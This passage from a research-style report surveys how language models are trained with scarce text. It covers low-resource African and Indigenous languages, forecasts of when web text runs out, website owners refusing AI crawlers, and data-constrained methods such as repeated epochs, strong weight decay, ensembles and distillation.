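D_t is the number of tokens in the target language, Dᵢ the number in a language chosen for its likely influence, and D_other everything else. Each τ is the value of a token in another language relative to one in the target language. The function S discounts repetition. If a language has U different tokens, then S(D) = D for the first epoch, and after that

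S(D) = U [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1)))/λ]

which can never exceed U(1 + 1/λ). As an invented example, take a language with 1 billion tokens and set λ to 0.5. However often the model rereads this text, it is worth at most 3 billion tokens. A related language with 100 billion fresh tokens and a τ of 0.1 adds another 10 billion.

Adding text in a second language often fails to help a model learn the target language. Longpre and colleagues compared models trained half on each of two languages with models trained on the target language alone. A score of zero meant that the mixed model needed twice as many tokens to reach the same loss, so the second language neither helped nor hurt. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39, so a second language did some harm on average. English was the most widely useful partner, ranking among the best five for 19 of 30 languages.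 Urdu and Pashto, which have less text, got no benefit from any partner.

Combining many languages works better, provided the model also grows. Longpre and colleagues estimate that covering four times as many languages, with no loss of quality in any of them, requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many tokens in total. Transfer between languages therefore improves data efficiency, since each language needs 32% less text. But it saves almost no compute, because training takes about 3.8 times as much, nearly the same as training four separate models.

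Adapting an existing model saves compute and can produce large gains. For models with 2 billion parameters, Longpre and colleagues found that fine-tuning a multilingual model beat training from scratch until the budget reached 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Even Vietnamese, which is fairly well supplied with text, has only about 51 billion words in *FineWeb2* (2025), a large collection of web text. In *AfriqueLLM* (2026), further training on African languages raised the average score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from 36.1 to 47.5 chrF++ for translation into English from 24 languages, although the scores for Twi and Wolof fell slightly.

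### Small models and volunteers

Developers at the University of Waterloo in Canada trained AfriBERTa (2021) only on 11 African languages, to test whether a model could work without training text from larger languages. They used 0.91 GB of text, mostly from BBC news and the web. This came to 108.8 million tokens, close to the word budgets that later contests imposed. The largest version had 126 million parameters, compared with 270 million in the smaller version of XLM-R, Facebook's model for 100 languages. AfriBERTa beat XLM-R and Google's multilingual BERT at recognising names and classifying texts in several languages, and was competitive in the others.

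This is good evidence that a gigabyte of text is enough for a useful model, but weaker evidence that leaving out English helps. According to *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025), XLM-R's training text covered only eight African languages. Yoruba and Igbo were not among them, so AfriBERTa had the advantage of being trained on them at all. Other researchers soon gave XLM-R the same advantage. According to *The Impact of Data Corruption on Named Entity Recognition for Low-resourced Languages* (2022), they made AfroXLMR by training XLM-R further on 20 languages, 17 of them African. Adapting a large model has since become the usual approach.

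AfriBERTa's developers could test their model partly because volunteers had made the test data. Masakhane, a network of African researchers and speakers founded in 2019, recruited people with no formal training in the field to collect and check translations, and in 2020 published the first results for more than 30 African languages. Its members then marked the names of people, places and organisations in news text in ten languages. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) describes a collaboration that gathered text and speech in 40 languages. A fine-tuned model with only a billion parameters scored 46.8 chrF++ on Twi and 30.9 on Yoruba, compared with 31.5 and 21.1 for Google Translate.

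Many of these groups are also short of compute. Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker (2021) named this combination in *The Low-Resource Double Bind* and tested one response, pruning, which removes the parameters closest to zero while the model trains. They trained models to translate from English into Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and German, using 200,000 sentence pairs per language from Jehovah's Witnesses magazines. Removing 50% to 80% of the parameters lowered the BLEU score by at most 5%. Human raters saw almost no difference in the translations when 90% were removed.

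On text unlike the magazines, such as software manuals, models with 90% of their parameters pruned did better than the full ones in all four languages. In German, the full model scored 62.0 BLEU on unusual sentences from the training data and the pruned one 24.9, but on new unusual sentences they scored 22.4 and 23.1. This suggests that the full model had memorised oddities of the magazines that didn't help it with other text. When Ahia and colleagues trained the German models on about ten times as much data, the pruned one lost its advantage.

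A method that saves compute can also help when data is scarce, but only until more data becomes available. Pruning here saves compute only when people use the model, because training starts from the full-size network. *AfriNLLB* (2026) applies pruning to NLLB-200, which Meta had already trained.

### One grammar book

More than half of the world's languages have both a dictionary and a grammar, even if they have almost no other text. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues proposed testing whether a language model could learn a language from these alone. They chose Kalamang, which fewer than 200 people in Indonesia speak and which hardly appears on the web. The model receives a grammar book of about 500 pages, a word list and 375 sentence pairs in its prompt, and then translates. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 did about as well as a person who had studied the same material. The result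 was attractive because linguists have already written such books for many languages.

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the book's example sentences and word pairs from its explanations. The table gives chrF++ scores for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
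| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book but account for all of the gain in translation into English and most of the gain into Kalamang. Aycock and colleagues narrowed the remaining gap to 0.7 points by formatting the examples neatly with word-by-word glosses, and found that scores depended on how many of the words in the test sentences also appeared in the prompt. For Guarani, in which the model already had some ability, adding the whole book lowered the score from 26.6 to 22.2.

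A 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200, fine-tuned on the grammar book's sentence pairs in an hour on one GPU, scored 34.2 for translation into Kalamang. Gemini scored 26.6 when given the same sentences in its prompt, though it was better at translating into English. Adding 400 sentence pairs raised the small model's scores in the two directions by 4.5 and 8.3 points. Back-translation improved translation into English but worsened translation into Kalamang, where the initial model was too poor. These were 2024 models, and newer ones may make better use of a grammar. For now, a team with a limited budget should probably spend it on translated sentences.

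### General models against specialised ones

General models used to trail specialised ones on African languages. *AfroBench* (2023), since updated with newer models, compared the two on 15 tasks in 64 languages, and models fine-tuned for each task beat all the general ones. The gap has closed for some languages and tasks. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) finds that Google's Gemini 2.0 sorts texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Translation into African languages was the hardest of the report's seven tasks.

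Translation results from 2026 conflict on whether small specialised models outperform large general ones. *AfriScience-MT* (2026) scored translations of scientific texts with COMET, a metric from a network trained on human ratings. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best, but a fine-tuned NLLB model with 1.3 billion parameters came within a point of it in 8 of 12 directions and tied in one. In *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM* (2026), specialised models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters outscored general models, including some at frontier scale. The two papers used different texts, and the quality of the specialised training data probably matters a lot. The small models are much cheaper to run.

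The clearest failures occur when models write in languages that have very little text. Alastruey and colleagues adapted Llama 3 to translate more than 1,600 languages and compared the result with other open models. The table shows chrF++ scores for translation from English, grouped by how much parallel text the target language has.

| Model | Parameters | High | Middle | Low | Very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
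| Alastruey and colleagues' model | 8 billion | 60.7 | 45.8 | 30.8 | 18.8 |
| NLLB-200 | 3 billion | 62.9 | 46.8 | 24.6 | 17.5 |
| Gemma 3 (general) | 27 billion | 62.6 | 40.9 | 24.0 | 14.8 |
| GPT-OSS (general) | 120 billion | 63.6 | 43.7 | 26.0 | 16.0 |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS does best on languages with plenty of text, and the specialised models do better than it as text gets scarcer. On a test of Bible passages in 1,560 languages, the new model's output was clearly better than random in about 1,200 languages, compared with 300 to 400 for the other models. The new model had an advantage, because it had trained on other parts of the Bible. GPT-OSS also ran with little reasoning, and the comparison left out closed frontier models, which may do better. But all four models score very low in the last column, so specialised work has not solved the problem.

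Training on a related language is often not enough for a model to translate a language with little text. *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* (2025) reports that the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, which had been trained on Paraguayan Guarani, was unusable for the related Guarani Mbya until researchers fine-tuned it. According to *Improving Indigenous Language Machine Translation with Synthetic Data and Language-Specific Preprocessing* (2026), the top systems in the 2023 AmericasNLP contest for Indigenous languages of the Americas mostly adapted large multilingual models such as NLLB-200, often with back-translated text.

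### New methods or new datasets

The shortage of text in small languages has mainly led researchers to build datasets. Examples include Masakhane's translations, FLORES-200, Meta's paid translations, and 605 paragraphs that Alastruey and colleagues wrote from scratch and professionals translated into 109 languages. The researchers' methods could not do without this data, as the Kalamang experiments also suggest.

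Most of the methods came from elsewhere or were general from the start. Sennrich and colleagues tested back-translation on German as well as Turkish. Researchers were searching the web for translated documents in the 1990s, and ParaCrawl, a European project, mined mostly European languages. Back-translation and web mining spread to languages with plenty of text because those languages also have little parallel text relative to ordinary text. Developers have since used machine translation to produce training text for language models. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) translates 155 million English documents into 36 languages, for a total of 4.8 trillion tokens.

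The results that depend most on a shortage of text have been the least widely adopted. Heavy pruning stopped improving German translation once there was enough German text, and a model trained on a gigabyte of text is no use to a laboratory that has thousands of times as much. The best-equipped laboratories also had little reason to study how to learn from so little text. Longpre and colleagues report that Meta trained Llama 3 on only 8% non-English text.

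## Web text that is running out or withheld

English has more text online than any other language, but the web is finite, and training sets have grown much faster than the web. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast in *Will we run out of data?* when training would use up all public human-written text. They later updated the forecast with figures for 2024.

### How much text there is

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages. The average page in Common Crawl, a public archive that most open training sets draw on, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Multiplying these estimates gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

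Much of this text is too poor to use. Villalobos and colleagues assume that, after removing duplicates, developers can train on 10% to 40% of it without hurting the model. They also assume that training on the same text several times multiplies the effective stock by three to five. The two adjustments nearly cancel out and leave an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. About three quarters of that comes from repeated training, so the web has only about 100 trillion tokens of good text.

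The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and their size had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 330 trillion in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues give equal weight to a projection from the compute that developers will be able to afford, assuming about 20 tokens per parameter. Since C ≈ 6ND and N = D/20, the amount of text is

D = √(20C/6)

The combined projections give a median date of 2028 for using up the stock of web text, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032. Training a model on all of it would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

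Large errors in the estimated stock of text hardly change the date when it runs out, because demand grows exponentially. If there were twice as much text, demand growing 2.4-fold a year would use it up only nine or ten months later. The growth rate matters more, since its 95% range of 1.9-fold to 3-fold a year by itself puts the date anywhere from 2027 to 2030. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than the formula recommends, because it is cheaper to run, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could bring the date forward by a year. Using private messages and closed social media could push it back by a year and a half, but would seriously harm privacy. Paying people to write more is hardly practical, because it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars for ten million people typing full time to produce about 70 trillion words a year.

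Published figures are roughly in line with the forecast so far. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 2025, 2.4 times as many. But Qwen3's total includes text generated by Alibaba's earlier models, and Kimi K2, another leading Chinese model from 2025, used only 15.5 trillion. The trend implies about 58 trillion for 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish how many tokens they train on, so it is hard to tell whether the most advanced models follow the trend.

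By this estimate, Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens equal about a third of the good text on the web. But Common Crawl holds 130 trillion tokens, and the same quality adjustment leaves 13 to 52 trillion. Groups that depend on Common Crawl may therefore be near their limit already, while companies that run their own crawlers have more text left to use.

### Owners who refuse

Website owners can also withhold their text. Most sites have a robots.txt file, which lists the crawlers (programs that download web pages) the owner wants to keep out. The file is a request with no legal force, though the major search engines respect it. In 2023 OpenAI and Google announced names that owners could list there to refuse AI training, and many soon did.

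In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) tracked the robots.txt files of sites that had supplied three large training sets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They counted a site's tokens as restricted if the site completely barred at least one of seven organisations, five of them AI developers. The restricted share rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024. Over a year, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% among the largest sites, and to nearly 45% among large news sites. This measure overstates the loss to any one developer. Among C4's largest sites, those that barred OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens, while those that barred Meta held only 4.1%.

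Terms of service restrict much more text. Longpre and colleagues estimate, with wide margins of error, that 45% to 55% of all tokens come from sites whose terms restrict crawling or reuse. Most crawlers ignore these terms.

Longpre and colleagues predicted that robots.txt files would restrict another 2% to 4% of tokens by April 2025, and they seem to have been about right. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) found that following the robots.txt files of January 2025 removed 8% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) counted sites rather than tokens, and found that 10.6% of the million most popular sites fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler in August and September 2025 and 9.1% blocked Anthropic's, compared with 4.0% for Google's search crawler.

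The sites that developers most want are the most likely to refuse AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports that 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler in May 2025, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

In quantity, though, the refusals matter little compared with the growth in demand. With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, losing 8% of the stock brings the date of exhaustion forward by about five weeks. Losing half, roughly the share that restrictive terms cover, would bring it forward by nine or ten months.

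### What obeying the refusals costs

Fan and colleagues trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The first model's data was drawn from all of FineWeb-Edu, and the second's only from sites in it that had not opted out of crawling. The first averaged 42.5% on ten general tests and the second 42.8%. A third model, whose data also excluded 1,158 news publishers, averaged 42.6%. Excluding the publishers may have had so little effect because other sites republish their news. Removing the sites that had opted out reduced the share of documents with a long word-for-word match to a *New York Times* article by only a quarter.

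All three models trained on the same number of tokens, so these results measure the effect of excluding the kind of text that owners withhold, not the effect of having less text. The model whose training data excluded the withheld text was also worse at facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting false claims written to mislead it.

The missing text mattered most in medicine. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without pages from medical sites that refuse crawlers. The medical pages raised its score on biomedical research questions from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Some of this may be chance, since adding mathematics and science pages instead raised the score on claims by 1.1 points. Withheld news and science pages made no clear difference on tests in their own fields.

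Apertus, a pair of models from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre, follows the same rule on a much larger scale. Its developers checked the robots.txt files of the two million sites with the most text (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). If a site refused AI crawlers in January 2025, they deleted its pages from every crawl back to 2013, including pages Common Crawl had collected before the refusal. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens. They kept text from sites with no robots.txt file.

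Both Apertus models trained on 15 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 models are the same sizes and used about as much text, so the compute was nearly equal. The table gives the models' average scores before any chatbot training.

| Model | General language tests | Factual knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4% | 53.2% |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5% | 58.9% |
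| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 66.7% |

The smaller Apertus does better than Llama on facts partly because many of the tests are multilingual, and about 40% of its training text is not in English. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in English, it scores 1.8 points lower than Llama. The larger Apertus is well behind on facts, but the refusals are probably not the main reason, because the smaller model was trained without the same sites. A larger model can retain more rare facts, so the missing pages might lower its scores somewhat more. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that they set the larger model's learning rate (the size of each update) too low, which would explain why the last phase of its training helped so little.

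### Training only on free text

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) followed a much stricter rule for *The Common Pile v0.1*, collecting only text that is in the public domain or has a licence allowing anyone to use it for any purpose. They excluded text written by models trained on unlicensed work. The 30 sources include patents, court decisions, research papers, British parliamentary debates, old books and computer code. They also transcribed 470,000 hours of freely licensed YouTube videos. They kept very little text from the web. They searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with a free licence, checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and accepted 537.

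The collection was 7.6 terabytes, most of it code. Filtering and removing duplicates left 1.8 terabytes, or about 460 billion tokens. Kandpal and colleagues then trained two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. To reach those totals, they repeated the better sources, six times for the first model and up to 16 times for the second. The table compares them with models trained on unlicensed text. The last column leaves out the two programming tests.

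| Model | Training tokens | Average of 11 tests | Average of 9 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1 trillion | 54.7% | 58.9% |
| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 53.4% | 59.9% |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 54.5% | 59.8% |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 57.4% | 60.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 55.8% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 2 trillion | 58.8% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3% | 69.1% |

Comma keeps up with models of equal compute, but only because it does well on programming tests. Without them, it is about one point behind at 1 trillion tokens. The other models also date from 2023 and early 2024, so Comma's developers could use what the field had since learned about filtering text.

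Kandpal and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, training identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from different collections. The model trained on their own text averaged 40.8%, while those trained on three earlier collections of free text averaged 36.2% to 37.6%. The model trained on FineWeb, a well-filtered collection of ordinary web pages, averaged 43.7%. FineWeb's lead was largest on questions of everyday common sense, probably because free text contains few personal blogs, hobby pages and tutorials.

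### More text or better methods?

These projects mostly found other text. Comma's design and training settings closely follow those of Meta's Llama models. Most of the work went into checking licences, transcribing speech, cleaning up scanned pages and deciding how often to repeat each source. When Kandpal and colleagues tried an automatic method for choosing the mixture of sources, it did no better than their own judgement.

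Apertus did use newer training methods. In a trial with 3 billion parameters, they reached the same loss as a standard recipe with 30% to 40% fewer tokens. That reduction is much larger than the 8% of data lost to refusals, but it is weak evidence that the refusals prompted the new methods. Using fewer tokens also reduces compute, which every laboratory wants, and Apertus had enough text to extend its planned training run from 9 trillion tokens to 15 trillion. The method most closely tied to copyright ignores about 2% of the tokens during training to stop the model from reciting what it has read, so it uses up data instead of saving it. Both projects also adopted their restrictions recently and by choice, so they are a weak test of what a long and unavoidable shortage would do.

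A law that enforced today's robots.txt files would do little to slow AI. The language model Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens collected in compliance with those files, and many of the facts on the withheld pages appear elsewhere.

A law that required permission for every text would limit training much more. The formula that Villalobos and colleagues use makes 460 billion tokens the right amount for a training run of about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. If four passes over the text were as good as four times as much fresh text, the figure would rise to about 10^24 FLOP. Villalobos and colleagues cite estimates of around 5 × 10^25 FLOP, 50 times more, for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, the largest models of 2023. The supply of free text is growing (about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later), but far too slowly to close that gap.

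The richest companies could close this gap by paying for text. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote a training set, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. A company that spends tens of billions on chips could afford that far more easily than a university. Some news sites already block every major AI crawler except the one run by a company that has bought a licence. Blocking also affects groups that cannot buy a licence. Sites with 13.3% of the tokens in the largest part of C4 barred Common Crawl, the archive that Apertus and most academic projects depend on.

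## Getting more from a fixed amount of text by spending compute

A developer who cannot find or buy more text can train on the same text more than once. Until about 2023, developers trained most large language models on their text only once, because the web held more than anyone had the compute to use. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, some for hundreds of passes over the same text, to measure how much a model gains from the repetition.

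### What a repeated token is worth

The first few repeats turned out to be nearly as good as new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. Repeating continued to help until about 16 epochs, and then the gains faded quickly. Muennighoff and colleagues described this with the curve that Longpre and colleagues later used for small languages. It replaces the number of training tokens in Hoffmann's formula with an effective number:

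D′ = U + U·R\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of different tokens, and R is the number of repeats after the first epoch. R\*, which corresponds to 1/λ, is a constant that Muennighoff and colleagues estimated at 15.4. By this formula, four epochs on a billion tokens are worth 3.7 billion fresh tokens, and 16 epochs are worth 10.6 billion. The limit is 16.4 billion, however many epochs are run.

They discounted surplus parameters in the same way, with a constant of only 5.3. Extra parameters therefore lose value sooner than extra epochs, and the researchers advised spending additional compute on both, but slightly more on epochs.

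The formula cannot represent a rising loss, but the loss did rise in some of the runs. This is overfitting, in which the model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting any other text. Muennighoff and colleagues excluded the runs where they had identified overfitting from their fit, and guessed that suitable regularisation, meaning any technique that discourages memorising, would prevent it.

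### 200 million tokens and no limit on compute

Two years later, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, showed that the guess was right. They started from the fact that web text grows about 3% a year, while the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold. At those rates, text would grow by 16% in five years and compute by a factor of a thousand. So they fixed the amount of text and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute.

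They used 200 million tokens of web text. At Hoffmann's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 10 million parameters, but their models had between 150 million and 1.4 billion. With the usual settings, these models overfitted. The loss of the 300-million-parameter model fell for some epochs and then rose, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the one with 600 million. The best loss was 3.75.

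What fixed this was weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each update. A parameter stays large only if the text keeps pushing it up, so the model has a harder time memorising the accidents of single sentences. The customary value is 0.1. The best values were 0.8 for the smallest model, 1.6 for the next and 3.2 for the two largest, so the much-quoted thirtyfold increase applies only to models that are very large for their text. Kim and colleagues also had to tune the learning rate and the number of epochs separately for each size. The loss then fell steadily as models grew:

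L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

N is in billions of parameters. The formula gives a loss of 3.60 for 300 million parameters, 3.51 for 600 million and 3.47 for 1.4 billion. Because the exponent is close to one, doubling the model's size removes about half of the loss above 3.43, and a model with 10 billion parameters would be within 0.005 of that limit.

### Comparing floors

Researchers normally compare two methods at equal compute. That comparison is of little use when compute is unlimited, because anyone could train a larger model. Kim and colleagues instead compare asymptotes, the values that the losses approach as compute grows without limit. The method with the lower asymptote will have the lower loss at some large enough compute budget, even if its loss is higher at every budget tried so far. Comparing asymptotes only makes sense for methods whose loss keeps falling as compute grows, so they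 needed the stronger weight decay first.

By this standard, an ensemble is better than one big model. An ensemble is a group of models that train separately and average their predictions. Each member trained on the same 200 million tokens, but from a different random start and with the data in a different order. As the number of 300-million-parameter members grows, the ensemble's loss approaches 3.34. Three members are enough to get below 3.43, the loss that a single model approaches as its size grows.

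The likely reason is that a text often contains several clues to the next word, and any one of them is usually enough to predict it. A single model tends to rely on the clue it picks up first. Separately trained models pick up different clues, and the average uses them all. This explanation comes from earlier theoretical work on a simplified problem, but one experiment supports it. Kim and colleagues trained ten models jointly, as parts of one network, and the result was only 0.02 better than a single model.

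Different settings also work best for a member of an ensemble than for a single model. Training each member for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay makes it overfit more, but lowers the ensemble's asymptote from 3.34 to 3.27. Also increasing the members' size without limit lowers it to 3.17.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss | How obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, best model | 3.75 | Measured |
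| Tuned weight decay, 300 million parameters | 3.57 | Measured |
| Tuned weight decay, infinitely large model | 3.43 | Extrapolated |
| Eight models of 300 million parameters | 3.32 | Measured |
| Infinitely many models of 300 million parameters | 3.27 | Extrapolated |
| Infinitely many, infinitely large models | 3.17 | Extrapolated twice |

To convert losses into amounts of text, Kim and colleagues ran the standard method on 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and drew a curve through its best results. The curve reaches a loss of 3.17 at about 1.03 billion tokens, or 5.17 times 200 million. The "5.17-fold data saving" therefore compares standard training with an ensemble that nobody could build. The safer figures to quote are for models they did build. Their best ensemble, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, saved 3.75-fold, and a single model of that size saved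 2.09-fold.

Training the ensemble's five models for 16 epochs each takes about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, about 11,000 times the compute of one pass over the same text with a 10-million-parameter model.

An ensemble also takes more compute to use, because every member has to run. Distillation avoids most of that extra compute. Kim and colleagues generated text with the eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained one new model of the same size on a mixture of 90% generated and 10% real text. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, keeping 83% of the ensemble's 0.25 improvement over the best single model.

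Distillation even worked with a single teacher. A model with a loss of 3.71 generated text to train a new model of the same size. The new model reached a loss of 3.44 when half its training text was real, but 4.07 when all of it was generated, so real text has to stay in the training mix.

In the most practical test, Kim and colleagues further trained Llama 3.2 3B, one of Meta's small models, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web text. An ensemble of eight of the resulting models averaged 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens, which they report as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency. Some of that improvement probably comes from better tuning, because the full-data model kept its original settings, while smaller batches alone (fewer passages per update) had raised the average on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. Stronger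 weight decay didn't help here.

### What held up in 2026

Strong weight decay did help again when models were trained from scratch. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million tokens, and the best weight decay values were again far above 0.1.

Their results also weaken the case for a rival approach, diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. Several studies had found these models better than ordinary ones when text is scarce. With the usual weight decay, Xu and colleagues found the same, with a loss of 3.60 for a diffusion model and 3.88 for an ordinary one. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on that model's true loss, so the two are roughly level, and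 most of the reported advantage came from comparing against badly tuned ordinary models.

Hiding some of the input tokens during training helps a little. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models to predict the next token both in the original text and in a copy with random tokens hidden. This lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much text, but it requires a second pass through the model at every step. The most striking test result, a ten-point gain on yes/no questions, is weak evidence because the score rose from 45% to 55%, and guessing gives 50%.

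The laws for dividing compute between epochs and parameters have changed more. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put overfitting into the formula. In its simplest version, with U and R as before, the loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

The last term grows with every repeat, and it grows faster when the model is large relative to the amount of text. Beyond some point, more epochs do harm, and training a larger model for fewer epochs works better, which is the opposite of the 2023 advice. Lovelace and colleagues tested both recommendations with 500 million tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Following the 2023 law, they trained a model with 950 million parameters for seven epochs and got a perplexity (e^L, so lower is better) of 19.3. Following a fuller version of their own law, they trained one with 2.2 billion parameters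 for three epochs and got 17.7. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting coefficient P by about 70%.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that R\* falls as models grow and as the text per parameter increases. Extrapolating from models of at most 600 million parameters, they conclude that the rule of four epochs holds only for models of about 3 billion parameters with 20 tokens per parameter, and that larger models should repeat text less. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) instead recommends increasing model size and epochs together until the loss stops improving.

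Some of this disagreement comes from the training settings. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, found that a recipe like the one from Lovelace and colleagues reached a loss of 3.35 on 100 million tokens at 10^19 FLOP, and then got worse with more compute. The recipe kept weight decay and learning rate the same at every scale. Baron and colleagues searched for the best values in 110 combinations of text, model size and epochs, and fitted formulas to them. The best weight decay, for example, is proportional to

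N^0.40 · R^0.66 / U^0.87

where R now counts all epochs, including the first. Doubling the model calls for about a third more weight decay, and doubling the text calls for 45% less. This replaces much of the costly search that Kim and colleagues had to do for every model.

Baron and colleagues then added the number of ensemble members to the scaling law. Their recipe reached a loss of 3.27 at 10^19 FLOP and just under 3.20 at 10^20. Tuned settings without ensembling lowered the loss at first, but it eventually rose again. So ensembles are worth the extra compute at budgets people actually have, which Kim and colleagues could not establish by comparing asymptotes.

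Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, changed two other settings that earlier work had held fixed. Cutting the batch size from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the loss from 3.124 to 2.977 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a billion tokens of text. Small batches make each update noisier, which probably makes memorising harder. Near the best batch size, a weight decay of 0.3 was enough. This result does not contradict Kim and colleagues, who already used batches of 64 and had a fifth as much text.

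However, their models read the text in the same order in every epoch. When Min cut the documents into new sequences each epoch, the loss fell from 3.011 to 2.971. With all of Min's changes, the number of useful epochs rose from 8 to 32 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 40 to 240 for a 153-million-parameter model. The number of times a text can usefully be repeated is therefore not fixed, and the limits of four and 16 epochs depend as much on the training methods of 2023 as on the text.

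### Research for a shortage that has not arrived

Kim and colleagues' growth rates are direct evidence that an expected shortage of text set a research agenda, because the study's design depends on them. The study ranks methods by what they achieve with infinite compute, which nobody who had to pay for compute would do. The 2026 papers start from the same mismatch between compute and text, and *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes regularisation with ensembling as one of several competing ways to use compute once text has run out.

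These researchers all had enough text and created the shortage themselves by discarding nearly all of it. Most worked at universities, and training on so little text also made "unlimited" compute affordable. This fits Hicks's hypothesis well if expected prices count as much as current ones, because compute was becoming cheaper relative to text and research moved towards using more compute.

These methods are old. Kim and colleagues point out that the best models on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text that was a standard test before web-scale training, already used ensembles, small batches and strong regularisation. Researchers largely dropped these techniques when text became plentiful and took them up again when they expected it to run short. This reversal is better evidence for an effect of scarcity than a single shift would be. The revived techniques also resemble the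 energy technologies that Popp suspected had come "off the shelf" in the 1970s. The expected shortage mainly led researchers to measure how much weight decay to use, how many epochs to train for, and when a second model is worth training.

### Who could use these methods

The leading laboratories have the most obvious use for these methods, but the experiments were tiny by their standards. The largest text collection on which Kim and colleagues trained models from scratch had 1.6 billion tokens, and Llama 3 trained on more than 9,000 times as many. Kim and colleagues predict that the saving will persist at any scale, because the fitted curves for their methods have nearly the same shape. If the loss L for two methods depends on the amount of text D as L = A/D^α + E, with the same α and E, the better method reaches a given loss with less text by a constant factor of (A_old/A_new)^(1/α). But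 each curve is fitted to four points, and for the ensembles each point is itself an extrapolation.

Such curves are unreliable far from the data they were fitted to. Kim and colleagues estimate that an infinitely large model with unlimited text would have a loss of about 1.9. Xu and colleagues fitted a different formula to models trained on the same kind of web text, and it implies a loss of 0.31.

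Training time may also become a limit before compute does. Small batches require many updates that must run one after another, so adding chips shortens the run only a little. Min estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens could need more than 20 years to reach its best loss. Ensembles avoid part of this problem because their members can train in parallel.

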